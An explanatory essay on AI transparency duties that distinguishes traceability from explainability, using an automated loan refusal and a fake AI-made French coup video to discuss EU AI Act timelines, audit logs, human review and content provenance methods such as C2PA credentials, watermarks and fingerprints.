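# Traceability and explanation: what transparency duties for AI outputs can and cannot demand

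## Two demands: who answers for an output, and why it came out that way

In law and policy on artificial intelligence (AI), transparency means duties to disclose how an AI system works, what it produced and who is responsible for it. These duties cover two separate demands, traceability and explainability. Traceability is the ability to establish from marks and records which system produced an output, under what conditions, and who answers for it. Explainability is the ability to give a person an understandable and true account of why a system produced a given output. An output is anything the system delivers, such as a credit score, a paragraph, a picture or a film clip. The European Union and China both have duties of each kind, and anyone who drafts or must meet one needs to know which kind it is, because the work differs. Traceability requires record-keeping and marking, while explainability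 requires analysis of the model itself, and for some models no available analysis is good enough.

### A refused loan and a false coup

Suppose a person applies online for a loan. The lender's software computes a score from the application form and the person's credit history. The score falls below the lender's cut-off, and the lender refuses the loan within seconds, without any employee looking at the file. The applicant has a steady income and has never missed a payment, and wants to know what went wrong.

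Regulators have dealt with refusals very like this one. Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company 492,000 euros after an algorithm rejected several customers' credit card applications despite their good credit standing, according to HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), the authority's interim account of the year's penalties. Clyde & Co's law firm commentary *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information’s €492,000 Fine* (2025) reports that no human oversaw the decisions and that the company did not explain them sufficiently when customers asked for the reasons. In a similar case in 2023, Berlin's authority fined a bank 300,000 euros after it refused to give a customer comprehensible reasons for an automated rejection, according to *Data protection supervisor imposes 550,000 euros in fines* on the city's website.

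The other case is a video that appeared on TikTok on 9 December 2025 and on Facebook shortly afterwards. In it, what looked like television journalists falsely reported that an unidentified colonel had seized power in France, and police lights flashed near the Eiffel Tower. According to heise online's *Fake news about coup*, the clip drew more than 12 million views and even fooled foreign heads of state. President Emmanuel Macron tried and failed to get Facebook to take it down. He said the company had told him that it broke none of its rules. The author turned out to be a 17-year-old in Burkina Faso who had learned to make AI videos from a YouTube course. He told the news agency AFP, in an interview published in Arab News' *Burkinabe teen behind viral French ‘coup’ video has no regrets* (2025), that he had hoped for advertising money and earned seven euros. He deleted the clip himself soon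 after French journalists began to contact him.

### Four questions

Someone faced with either output can ask:

1. Was AI used?
2. Whose system was it?
3. Who answers for the output?
4. Why this output?

Traceability covers whether AI was used, whose system it was and who answers for the output, while explainability covers why the system produced that output rather than another.

A refused loan applicant knows who answers for the decision, because the refusal carries the lender's letterhead and a supervisor can fine the lender. It is less clear to the applicant whether AI was used. An instant refusal suggests a machine, but the lender may not mention one in the letter. The applicant also cannot see whether the lender built the scoring system, bought it from a software firm or took the score from a credit agency. The lender knows all this, and a supervisor can require it to tell. But the applicant,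 like the Hamburg customers, lacks the reason for the result, namely which facts in the file pushed the score below the cutoff.

The video is almost the opposite case. Viewers could not tell whether AI was used, and that caused most of the harm, because a viewer who knows that a clip is synthetic has no reason to worry about a coup. A watermark can show whose system made a video, provided that it survives, but it is easy to hide. *Video of Spanish coup a case of AI imagination*, a fact-check by the Australian news agency AAP, examines a similar hoax, a Facebook clip of armed men storming the Spanish lower house. Somebody had put emojis over the visible moving watermark that OpenAI's generator Sora 2 adds to its videos. A reverse image search led the fact-checkers to an earlier copy on TikTok with the watermark still showing, so people could find out which system had made the clip, but only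 if they looked for another copy.

It is harder still to say who answers for the French video. Journalists found its author, but an author is not automatically a responsible person, meaning a natural or legal person who must answer for an output and whom somebody can sanction or compel to correct it. He was a minor living outside France, he remained anonymous in the published reports, and he deleted the clip by choice. Facebook could have removed it but saw no grounds to. The company that supplied the generator is another candidate, and a legal duty has to specify who among them is responsible.

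The question of why the video came out that way has two parts. The first is why the teenager made it. He wanted money, and he told AFP that he had also made it "to scare people". The second is why the generator drew that particular colonel and street in response to his instructions. This is a technical question, and an answer would have helped neither Macron nor the viewers.

The Hamburg customers had a company that answered for the decision, but they had no adequate reasons for it. The opposite is rarer in practice. Suppose a loan comparison website computes refusals from a published points table. Everybody begins with 600 points, loses 60 for a payment missed in the past year and 50 for less than a year in the current job, and needs 500 to pass. An applicant who ends on 490 knows why and can check the sum. Suppose also that the missed payment is an error, the website keeps no records, and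 the website, the lender and the firm that wrote the table each attribute the decision to one of the others. The applicant can then explain the refusal in full, but nobody has to act on that explanation.

Traceability and explanation are only partly independent. Explaining last month's score truthfully requires knowing which version of the model ran and on which data, and normally only a record can provide that. The points table is an exception because it is short, public and unchanging, which few modern scoring models are. Poor traceability therefore tends to make explanation worse too, but a lender can keep excellent records and still be unable to explain its scores.

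### The 2019 guidelines and their fallback

In Europe, the word "transparency" has covered both demands since at least 2019, when the High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel appointed by the European Commission, published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The guidelines list transparency as one of seven requirements and divide it into traceability, explainability and communication. PANELFIT's *Ethical and legal issues*, an online guide for people who work with AI, restates the three parts. Traceability means documenting the datasets, how they were gathered and labelled, the algorithms, and the system's decisions. Explainability covers both the technical process and the human decisions around it, such as an organisation's reasons for using the system. Communication means that a system must not pass itself off as human, and that people are told what it can and cannot do.

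This division does not match the four questions neatly. Whether AI was used comes under communication. Who answers for an output comes under accountability, which is a separate requirement from transparency. *Two Means to an End Goal* (Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues, 2025) describes accountability as ensuring that actors take or receive responsibility for a system and its outcomes throughout the system's life. "Traceability" in the guidelines therefore mostly means documentation, which is narrower than the ability to trace an output to a person.

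The expert group asked for an explanation "to the extent possible" when a decision significantly affects someone. For black-box models, whose inner workings people cannot follow, it named other measures to use instead, including traceability and auditability. A system is auditable if an inspector can examine it and its records.

This fallback is sensible, but it meets a different demand from the one that failed. With good records, an auditor can confirm that the lender ran the approved version of its model on the right person's file, and can rerun the model on thousands of past applications to look for a pattern of unfair refusals. These checks may well uncover a mistake, but if they find none, the applicant still does not know which facts counted against the application or what to dispute. In the case of the coup video, the same fallback loses almost nothing, because nobody needed the technical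 explanation.

The expert group accepted that making a system more explainable may make it less accurate. This also creates an incentive problem, because a lender could choose an opaque model for its accuracy and then claim that explanation is impossible. The guidelines are not binding, so in 2019 such a claim had no legal consequence, but a binding duty that borrows the phrase "to the extent possible" must specify who judges what is possible. Schmude and colleagues point out that later policy texts which provide for explanations do not specify whether these should concern the single decision or the system as a whole, or whether people should get them before or after the decision.

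The two demands have since appeared together well outside technology policy. *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV's 2026 encyclical on AI, calls for clearly defined responsibility at every stage and for identifiable people who must justify decisions.

### Roles and tools

EU law assigns duties by role. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority in a professional activity. If the lender bought its scoring software, the software firm is the provider and the lender is the deployer. A lender that built its own is both. The company that offers a video generator is a provider. It is arguable whether a 17-year-old seeking advertising money is a deployer, because that depends on whether his activity counts as professional.

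Marking means adding a machine-readable sign that AI made or altered the content. Labelling means telling people the same thing in a notice they can see or hear. Under the EU's AI Act, providers add the marks and deployers tell people when they are looking at a deepfake, according to a May 2026 European Commission announcement reprinted in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations*. But a sign added by the provider can also serve as a label, as the moving sign on Sora 2 videos does.

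A log is a stored record of what a system received, did and produced, and of who acted on it. For the refused loan, it would hold the applicant's data as the software read them, the version of the model, the score, the cut-off and the time of the refusal. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after the output, for instance by changing the applicant's income or debts in the input data and recording how the score changes. Because this method is separate from the process that produced the score, the explanation can sound convincing and still be wrong about the cause.

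### When the EU duties start

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties begin in stages. In July 2026 the European Parliament and the Council amended this schedule through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Official Journal published it on 24 July as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), and it took effect on 27 July. Much of the change concerns high-risk systems, meaning AI used in a regulated product or for a purpose the Act lists as sensitive, such as hiring or credit scoring.

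| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Article 50, on marking, labelling and telling people that they face an AI system; generators new to the market must mark their outputs at once |
| 2 December 2026 | End of the grace period for marking by generators that were on the market before 2 August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the stand-alone uses in Annex III of the Act |
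| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones |

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the high-risk duties as well, and papers that predate the amendment still give that date, which is now wrong. The legislators postponed the start because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the national authorities. The Commission had proposed that the start date depend on its own finding that the standards were ready. The Council and Parliament both rejected that and set fixed dates, according to the law firm account in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The grace period for marking was also agreed late in the negotiations. The Commission and the Council had wanted six months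 and Parliament three, and they settled on four. The duty to tell users that they are dealing with an AI system kept its original date of 2 August 2026, as another law firm, Lewis Silkin (2026), notes.

The coup video went online almost eight months before Article 50 applied. Generators already on the EU market by then have had to mark their outputs since 2 December 2026. A provider that fails to do so risks a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reported both the duty and the fine on the day the duty took effect.

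The loan applicant has longer to wait. The high-risk duties, including log-keeping, start for credit scoring on 2 December 2027, but a system already on the market by then comes under them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Once the provider has lawfully placed one copy on the market before that date, it can keep supplying copies of the same design under the exemption. A private lender could in principle run a 2026 scoring model into the 2030s without ever meeting those duties. Few lenders will want to leave a credit model unchanged for that long, so how long the exemption lasts will often depend on whether retraining a model on newer data counts as a significant design change. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law and the basis of the Hamburg fine, already applies to the lender.

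## Connecting an output to a person who can answer for it

A lender that wants to trace its refusals has to start before the first application arrives. It names a person to answer for the system, sets up the software to record what an investigator would need, prints a reference to that record on every refusal letter, and gives that person the power to stop or correct the system. It has to start this early because nobody can later recover what the software never recorded, and someone appointed after the first complaint had no chance to prevent it.

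The record has to cover more than the refusal itself. In *Outlining Traceability* (2021), the computer scientist Joshua Kroll argues that traceability means establishing how a system worked, how its makers created it, and for what purpose. In *Accountability Capture* (2025), Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues make a similar distinction between records from a system, which describe what it did, and records about a system, such as test results, risk assessments and staff manuals. Someone investigating the refused loan needs both kinds. The log shows that version 14 of the model refused the applicant, but only the lender's paperwork shows who approved version 14 and which tests it had passed.

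### Assigning the role

Accountability is a relationship between two parties (Kroll 2020, slides), so besides naming a responsible person, the lender must decide whom that person answers to and for what. One workable arrangement is for the head of consumer lending to answer to the board and the supervisory authority for the whole system, and for each reviewer to answer for the refusals they approve. The head of lending can withdraw a model version, move the cut-off or hire more reviewers, whereas a reviewer can only overturn a single refusal. A reviewer who sees the same error thirty times in a week therefore needs a quick way to get the system stopped. If the reviewer can only email the software supplier, nobody at the lender really has the power to correct the error.

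*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) shows how an organisation can record such assignments. Its audit trail is a chronological ledger of technical events, such as a training run or a change of settings, and human decisions. A manager can enter an approval, a waiver (permission to depart from the usual controls for a limited time or purpose) or an attestation, for example that testing is complete. Each of these entries records the decision's owner, the reason, the model or deployment it covers and any conditions. An organisation can also add a rule that no high-risk deployment goes ahead without prior approval.

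Ojewale and colleagues illustrate the need for an audit trail with an imagined bank. A customer follows a chatbot's mortgage advice, and the bank's underwriters later find the product unsuitable for the customer's income. Investigators want to know which version of the model was live, which instructions and settings it ran with, who approved the launch, and whether anyone applied an emergency fix. In many organisations the answers are scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads. With an audit trail, the investigators can look them up by date. They would still have to interview staff and analyse the logs to learn why this customer got bad advice because, as Ojewale and colleagues concede, an audit trail gives the order of events but not their causes.

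### What a usable log holds

Suppose the lender replaces its scoring software with an assistant built on a language model. The assistant reads the application, looks up the relevant passages of the lending policy, queries a credit agency and drafts a refusal. An employee must approve the draft before it goes out. The log entry for one refusal needs eight fields, linked by the reference number on the letter.

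| Field | Content for one refusal | What the lender loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | When the application came in, when the assistant answered, when the reviewer opened the file and when she decided | The order of events, for instance whether a policy change came before or after the refusal, and any idea of how long the review took |
| Model and prompt version | The exact model, its standing instructions and its settings | The chance to repeat the test, and the means to find everyone else whom the same faulty version refused |
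| Input reference | A pointer to a stored copy of the application as the assistant read it | The difference between wrong data and a wrong judgement on correct data |
| Retrieved documents | The policy passages that the assistant looked up, with their dates | The difference between a misread policy and an outdated one |
| Tool calls | The query to the credit agency, its parameters and the reply | The means to tell whether the agency or the assistant made the mistake |
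| Output | The draft refusal, word for word | Proof of what the assistant wrote, as opposed to what an employee changed |
| Reviewer | The identity and role of the employee who decided | Anybody to question about the decision |
| Action taken | Approved, altered or overturned, and any later correction | Knowledge of whether the draft had any effect on the applicant |

A lender that saves storage by keeping only the input and the model version often cannot regenerate a language model's output, because the software usually picks each word partly at random and can give a different answer to the same input. The *AI Assessment Catalog*, published as *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), therefore calls for logs of both inputs and outputs. For methods with a random element, it also calls for developers either to store the intermediate results needed to reproduce or trace a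 result, or to justify leaving them out. Developers can check whether a smaller record would be enough, such as the random seed, which is the number that starts the sequence of random choices. A lender that rents its model from a supplier may not have access to any of this, and once the supplier retires the version, the lender cannot rerun it and the stored output is the only evidence.

Full logs accumulate personal data about applicants and also track employees. Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 practitioners and found that some employees resist record-keeping introduced for accountability. Reviewers might object to the two timestamps in the table, for example, because a manager could use them to push for faster work as easily as an investigator could use them to check whether reviews were rushed. Ojewale and colleagues recommend logging as little sensitive text as possible, and their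 demonstration software stores a hash of each request and response by default. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a text, and any change to the text produces a different one. The lender can use it to confirm that the applicant's letter matches the one the system produced, but nobody can reconstruct the letter from it, so the lender still needs to keep the full text somewhere, under tighter access rules.

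### Recording which version ran

The version field is probably the hardest to get right, though it looks trivial. What an assistant does depends on the model, the instructions, the documents it can search, the tools it can call and the settings, and each of these can change while the lender's own code stays the same. A label such as "version 14" is reliable only if somebody keeps it up to date. A hash of the whole configuration would be much safer, since it changes whenever the configuration does.

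Few organisations get such a hash without building it themselves. In *From Traceability to Justifiability*, Azarang (2026) surveyed the documentation of 47 platforms for releasing software or running models and agents, and found none that records a hash of the full configuration by default. Sixteen of the 27 platforms for models and agents keep numbered versions instead, which do not always identify exactly what ran. On Vercel, for instance, a team can change the rules that determine which model answers without changing the deployment's identity. OpenAI had scheduled its prompt versioning to shut down on 30 November 2026, which leaves customers to keep that record themselves. The survey covers only default settings as the platforms document them, so a careful customer could keep better records.

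Records of who approved a release are also patchy. Thirteen of the 20 platforms for ordinary software delivery store the approver by default, compared with eight of the 27 for models and agents. Several store who requested a deployment but not who approved it. One replaces the approver's name with the name of whoever last edited the entry.

Azarang also argues that a complete trace can still fail to justify a release. He proposes a check, which he calls justifiability, of whether the evidence available at the time supported the release. Unlike a trace alone, this check can block a release. The deployed software and the running configuration must be the ones that were tested, and the test results must come from that configuration, not an earlier one. An authorised person must also have approved that same configuration, in the right order relative to the evidence. If a manager at the lender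 approves version 14 on Monday and an engineer rewrites the assistant's instructions on Tuesday, the approval covers a configuration that is no longer running. Azarang began from a real case of this sort, in which a release went through on fourteen evidence records that all had an empty identity field, and the pipeline's own checks did not flag the gap. His test does not cover whether the approver thought about the decision.

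### Making tampering visible

A log that the lender can quietly edit is weak evidence in a dispute with an applicant. Ojewale and colleagues use a hash chain, in which every entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it:

*h*ₙ = SHA-256(entry *n*, *h*ₙ₋₁)

SHA-256 is a standard hash function, and *h*ₙ is the fingerprint stored with entry *n*. If someone changes the reviewer's name in entry 50, that entry's fingerprint no longer matches its content. If the forger recomputes the fingerprint, the new value no longer matches the one used in entry 51, and so on to the end of the log. An auditor who recomputes the fingerprints in order can tell where to look from the first mismatch.

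A chain on its own fails to detect two kinds of tampering. A forger who controls the whole file can recompute every fingerprint from entry 50 onwards, and the result will pass the check. Deleting the newest entries leaves a shorter chain that also passes. Both methods fail if the lender regularly deposits the latest fingerprint with an outsider, and Ojewale and colleagues list external timestamping services and cryptographic signatures among the stronger options. These measures don't ensure that the entries were true when they were recorded.

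### Suppliers and agents

Few lenders build everything themselves. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes AI supply chains in which separate firms may provide the computing power, the data, the model, the fine-tuning and the application, often with little documentation of who depends on whom. Responsibility is then spread across these firms. It is also hard to trace an output back to the system that produced it, partly because different systems can produce the same output. Tracing becomes harder still when one system's outputs are used to train another.

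The lender can hardly ask its model supplier for the complete training records. As a compromise, Ojewale and colleagues propose that the supplier publish a signed reference to an entry in its own log, with a few harmless details such as the model version and the hashes of the relevant files. The lender stores the reference, and an auditor can later confirm that the two logs correspond without seeing the supplier's secrets. This works only if the supplier keeps such a log and agrees to share the references, so the lender should negotiate these terms before signing the contract.

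Agents, meaning AI systems that carry out a chain of actions with tools, need a longer record. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to log inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs and outcomes. It also asks for reasoning traces, including the plans an agent rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions, although written reasoning may not reflect what actually drove the agent. Suppose the lender's agent asks a second agent, run by an income-verification firm, to confirm a salary. If the two firms use different case numbers, an investigator may never match their records. The Singapore document makes the operator of the orchestration layer, the software that hands out tasks to the agents, responsible for keeping the trail coherent. Here that would be the lender. Whether an agent must also tell the people it deals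 with whom it acts for is a question of disclosure.

### What the AI Act requires

Four articles of the AI Act govern the link between a high-risk system's outputs and a person. They apply to the lender from 2 December 2027, as do the other high-risk duties. According to the law firm Heuking (2026), the Commission must publish guidelines on the high-risk requirements by 1 August 2027, which leaves companies four months to apply them.

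The EU AI Act's *Article 12* obliges providers to build high-risk systems that can record events automatically over their whole lifetime. The rest of the scheme appears in the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024):

- Under Article 12, the logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and must support monitoring by the provider and the deployer.
- Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.
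- Under Article 19, the provider keeps the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise.
- Under Article 26, the deployer assigns oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It monitors the system, suspends use if it has reason to see a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and keeps the logs under its own control for at least six months. It must also tell people that it uses a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them.

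Under the last duty, the loan applicant will learn whether AI was used. The logging duty is vaguer than it looks, because the EU AI Act lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd by camera. Those logs must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. Article 14 requires at least two such people to confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions in policing and border control. The Act has no such list for credit scoring, so a lender could keep logs that serve all the purposes in Article 12 and still leave out the name of the employee who approved a refusal.

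Six months is also short for a dispute over a loan. If an applicant discovers the consequences of a refusal eight months later, when a landlord asks about it, the lender may already have lawfully deleted the log entry. Banks and other regulated financial institutions keep their logs as part of the records that financial services law already requires, and they often have to keep those records for longer. China sets its own retention periods.

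### Is a name enough?

Rules of this kind assume that a named person can take responsibility for what a machine produced. Under the EU's labelling rules, a person's editorial responsibility can even remove the need to label an AI-written text. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias questioned this assumption. He started with an ordinary machine that has an operating manual. Its operator is responsible for what it does as long as it behaves as documented, but not if its brakes fail without warning, because nobody can be responsible for what they could not control. A learning machine changes its behaviour through experience, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do, even in principle. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face harms for which nobody can justly be held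 responsible.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* disputes both steps, arguing that autonomous systems do not necessarily create a gap and that a gap would not necessarily be a problem. Kroll (2018) had already challenged the premise on different grounds in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, arguing that the people who put a system to use have always judged it adequate for some purpose, and can answer for that judgement even if they cannot follow each calculation. This seems right for the lender as a company. It chose the assistant, set the cut-off and could have tested both, and the Hamburg authority did not need to find a guilty employee before it fined the firm. Matthias himself later told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

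It is less clear for the employee who approves the refusals. One influential account of what she would need comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where the campaign group Article 36 introduced the term "meaningful human control" in 2013 (Liu and Xu 2025, *Human-controllable AI*). *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven 2018) sets two conditions for such control. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. The tracing condition requires that every outcome be traceable to at least one person in the chain of design and operation who has a proper technical and moral understanding of the system.

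A log entry with a name therefore meets only part of the tracing condition, since the named person may understand nothing about the system, and it does not help meet the tracking condition. If the lender wants to refuse only people who are unlikely to repay, but the assistant refuses people who moved house recently, the system fails to track the lender's reasons no matter how well the log is kept. The conditions also do not require anyone to approve each output, so a well-informed designer could satisfy the tracing condition without seeing any applications.

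Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) argue in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that for many serious decisions a person must decide the individual case, because designers and buyers often cannot foresee a particular bad output and may have done nothing wrong. They add that this person must know the system's reasons. In their example, a personnel manager named Herbert uses an accredited hiring system that recommends rejecting April, a Black woman, because of a hidden bias. Herbert follows the recommendation. He knows that he is rejecting April but has no way to find out that he is discriminating against her, so on a standard view of moral responsibility he is not to blame for the discrimination. If the system had shown that her university, hobbies and postcode weighed most in its recommendation, he might have become suspicious and compared her with similar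 candidates.

In their harder case, Herbert ranks April among the best three candidates, for good but inconclusive reasons, and the system leaves her out. The system may have detected a pattern of people with her qualifications soon moving on to better jobs, or it may be biased. Without its reasons, Herbert cannot tell which, so his decision is arbitrary whichever way he decides. When he and the system agree, its recommendation changes nothing. An unexplained recommendation is therefore either superfluous or damaging to the responsibility that the human was supposed to bear.

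Baum and colleagues accept the objection that Herbert can trust whichever of the two has been right more often, but only where good track records exist, and they doubt that such records are common. In lending, for example, a lender learns which borrowers default but never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so wrongful refusals hardly show up in anyone's track record.

The argument covers moral blame but not legal liability. A legislator can still make the lender pay for every wrongful refusal, regardless of what anyone knew. But the argument does rule out treating the reviewer's name as proof that somebody responsible made the decision.

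### Control and testing without reasons

Several philosophers think demanding reasons is a mistake, at least when a system has been shown to work. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, sets out their case before answering it. Alex London argued in 2019 that medicine has long relied on treatments that work for reasons nobody fully understands. If doctors preferred an explainable system to a more accurate one, some diseases would go undetected and some patients would undergo needless tests. Durán and Jongsma (2021) hold that a doctor may trust a system's result if a reliable process produced it. Reliability, in their view, includes expert scrutiny and sound methods as well as a good test score. Krishnan (2020) adds that discrimination shows up in the distribution of outcomes, so an auditor can find and correct it without examining how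 the model works internally.

These are strong arguments about systems that act alone, and Krishnan's point is a good reason to keep logs, since an auditor needs them to compare outcomes. Buijsman replies that high-risk systems rarely act alone. A person usually stands between the output and the decision, and the system's accuracy is a poor guide to the accuracy of the two together. He adds that mistakes need correcting afterwards, and that a customer who disputes the reasoning behind a decision, rather than the data, has to know what the reasoning was. He would still allow opaque systems where the human can explain the final decision without referring to the system at all, but not where the system in effect makes the decision and a human merely checks it. That would rule out the lender's assistant, which drafts complete refusals for approval.

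### Whether reviewers catch errors

Buijsman's reply depends on how people behave when they check a machine, and the experiments he collects are discouraging. In a study by Dell'Acqua (2022), 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with the help of an AI system. Recruiters whose system was right 85% of the time did worse than those whose system was right 75% of the time. They also spent less time and clicked less, which suggests that the more accurate system had made them less careful. The more experienced recruiters did better with the less accurate system but worse with the more accurate one.

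People can also rely too little on a system. Schemmer and colleagues (2023) asked participants to judge whether hotel reviews were deceptive, then showed them the verdict of a system that was 86% accurate and let them reconsider. When the two disagreed, participants kept their own answer 72% of the time. Buijsman gives their accuracy as 53.9% with the system and 55.5% without it. These figures are slightly puzzling, because even if participants had chosen at random which 28% of disagreements to switch on, their accuracy should have risen by about eight points. Either they tended to switch in the wrong cases, or the two averages are not directly comparable. Still, the study shows that an accurate system may do little to improve the final decision.

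Telling reviewers how accurate a system is helps less than one might expect. In Yin and colleagues (2019), participants who were told that a model was 95% accurate agreed with it 81% of the time, and those told it was 60% accurate still agreed 75% of the time. Training can also backfire. In an experiment with 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group, those who used GPT-4 for a business problem that it handled badly gave answers 23% worse than colleagues without it. The drop was 29% among those who had received brief training in using the tool and 16% among those who had not. The training taught consultants to get results from the tool, not to catch its errors, so the finding does not refute the training requirement in Article 26, but a deployer should not assume that every course will work.

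Most of these studies used simulated tasks, several of them with lay participants, and none measured credit officers at work. The studies date from 2019 to 2024. The systems have improved greatly since, but Dell'Acqua's study of recruiters suggests that reviewers may check a better system less.

Experiments give only limited support to Baum and colleagues' assumption that the system's reasons would help. In most, the usual technical explanations, such as scores for the importance of each input, brought little or no improvement. Buijsman thinks this is because they do not make the system understandable, and points out that participants who saw them could not predict its behaviour any better. Results were better in a few studies, including one by de Jong and colleagues (2025), whose explanations made the answer easier to check. In a 2024 experiment by Spatola with reasoning puzzles, participants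 who saw only a chatbot's answers kept relying on it after its accuracy dropped, and explanations seemed to reduce that risk. For the lender, an explanation that is easy to check would show the reviewer the line in the credit report that supports the refusal next to the policy rule it supposedly breaches, so that she can compare the two.

### Four hundred refusals in a day

Even a good explanation takes time to read. Suppose one employee approves 400 of the assistant's refusals in an eight-hour day. She has 72 seconds for each file if she never takes a break. At 250 words a minute, she can read 300 words, perhaps the draft letter and part of the application, but not the credit report as well. If 5% of the refusals are wrong, she has to find 20 wrong ones among the 400 each day.

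Each of the 400 log entries has all eight fields, including her name. When an applicant complains, the lender can produce the entry within minutes and point to the employee who approved the refusal. She is then close to what Madeleine Clare Elish called a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash, and the human in Elish's comparison protects the system by absorbing the blame. In Kroll's summary, such people are "present only to be blamed for the system's failures".

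The same entries contain evidence in her defence if the lender recorded when she opened each file and when she decided. An investigator can see that she made 400 decisions about a minute apart, and can count how many refusals she overturned. If she overturned none in three months, either the assistant is nearly perfect or her approval means very little. The AI Act sets no minimum time per case, but a supervisor could reasonably argue that somebody with 72 seconds per case lacks the "necessary support" that Article 26 requires.

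The lender can test whether the reviewer has real control over the outcome by adding refusals it knows to be wrong to her queue and holding back the letters. If she catches 3 out of 20, she has little control, and more training is unlikely to change that if she has to work at the same pace. At ten minutes a file, she could review 48 a day, and the lender would need nine reviewers to get through 400. The decision to employ only one mattered most for the wrongly refused applicants, so the audit trail should also record who made it, when and why.

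## Marking AI content so that its source can be found

An investigator can use the reference number on a refusal letter to find the lender's log because the lender issues both. A video has no such number, and people copy it from one platform to the next, so the mark of its origin has to be attached to the file or embedded in the picture. A provider can attach signed metadata to the file, hide a watermark in the content, or store a fingerprint of every output and compare suspicious files with the collection. A match normally identifies a system or the company that runs it, but seldom the person who typed the request, and it never shows why the system produced that output.

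### Signed metadata

The leading standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body that grew out of projects by Adobe, the BBC and Microsoft. Its basic unit is the manifest, also called a Content Credential. According to *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), a manifest may record whether AI generated or edited the content, which camera or AI tool took part, when somebody signed the record, and who signed it. imgkey, an anonymous explainer site, describes how the parts fit together. In outline, a generator does the following:

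1. It writes its statements, which C2PA calls assertions, for example that an AI model made the whole picture.
2. It computes a hash of the file, leaving out the space where the manifest will go. This "hard binding" ties the manifest to one exact file.
3. It collects the hashes of the assertions and the file in a single record, the claim.
4. It signs the claim with the provider's private key and adds a certificate that shows whose key it is.

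Anyone with suitable software can then recompute the hashes and check the signature and the certificate. As in the lender's hash chain, a forger who changes "made by AI" to "taken with a camera" leaves a mismatch. An editing program can add its own manifest, so a file may carry a chain of manifests from the camera or generator to the last edit.

A valid signature proves who vouched for the record and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the record is true. C2PA (2025) acknowledges this, and adds that provenance can have gaps when somebody edits a file without updating its credentials. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) points out that the specifications promise to detect only tampering with the credentials and changes to the file outside an "exclusion range", so changes within that range can go unnoticed. It also accuses some of the standard's advocates of overstating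 what the technology delivers.

The bigger practical problem is that the manifest is easily removed. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), screenshots, re-encoding and most upload paths strip it, and although a manifest is evidence of provenance, a missing one is not evidence either way.

### Watermarks in pictures

A watermark survives a screenshot because it is part of the picture. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's SynthID system, which uses two neural networks. An encoder alters the pixels of a finished picture too slightly for people to notice. A decoder then looks for the resulting pattern, without needing the original picture or the prompt. Since the encoder works on finished pictures, Google can use it with any image generator.

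Besides marking an image as AI-generated, the watermark can hold a payload, a short string of bits that might identify the generator. Designers have to balance the size of the payload against picture quality and robustness. If the mark could be visible, they could easily make a large payload that survives heavy editing.

In principle, a provider could use those bits for an account number. It could also keep a record of which account made which picture. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) notes that such records raise privacy concerns, depend on the cooperation of companies in several jurisdictions, and fail when people run open-source tools on their own computers. A watermark on the false coup video would therefore have identified the company behind the generator. Only that company could then have traced the video to the teenager's account, if it had kept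 the records and was willing or obliged to hand them over.

### Fingerprint databases

A fingerprint is a short code computed from how a picture looks or a recording sounds. Unlike the hashes in the lender's log, it changes only slightly when the content does, so two copies of a picture at different compression levels have very similar fingerprints. The provider stores the fingerprint of each output in a registry and does not alter the output. Somebody who later finds a copy computes its fingerprint and searches the registry for a close match.

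The provider can store whatever it chooses in the registry with the fingerprint. If it includes the original manifest, lost credentials can be recovered. According to imgkey, the producer registers the manifest and relies on a watermark or fingerprint to find it again after a platform has stripped it from the file.

Close matches can also be accidental, and they become more likely as the registry grows. imgkey puts the false-positive rate of widely used fingerprinting schemes at around one in a million. If that rate applies to each comparison, one search of a registry with ten million pictures would return about ten false matches. A registry also covers only the outputs entered in it. The EU's code of practice on marking treats this technique as optional.

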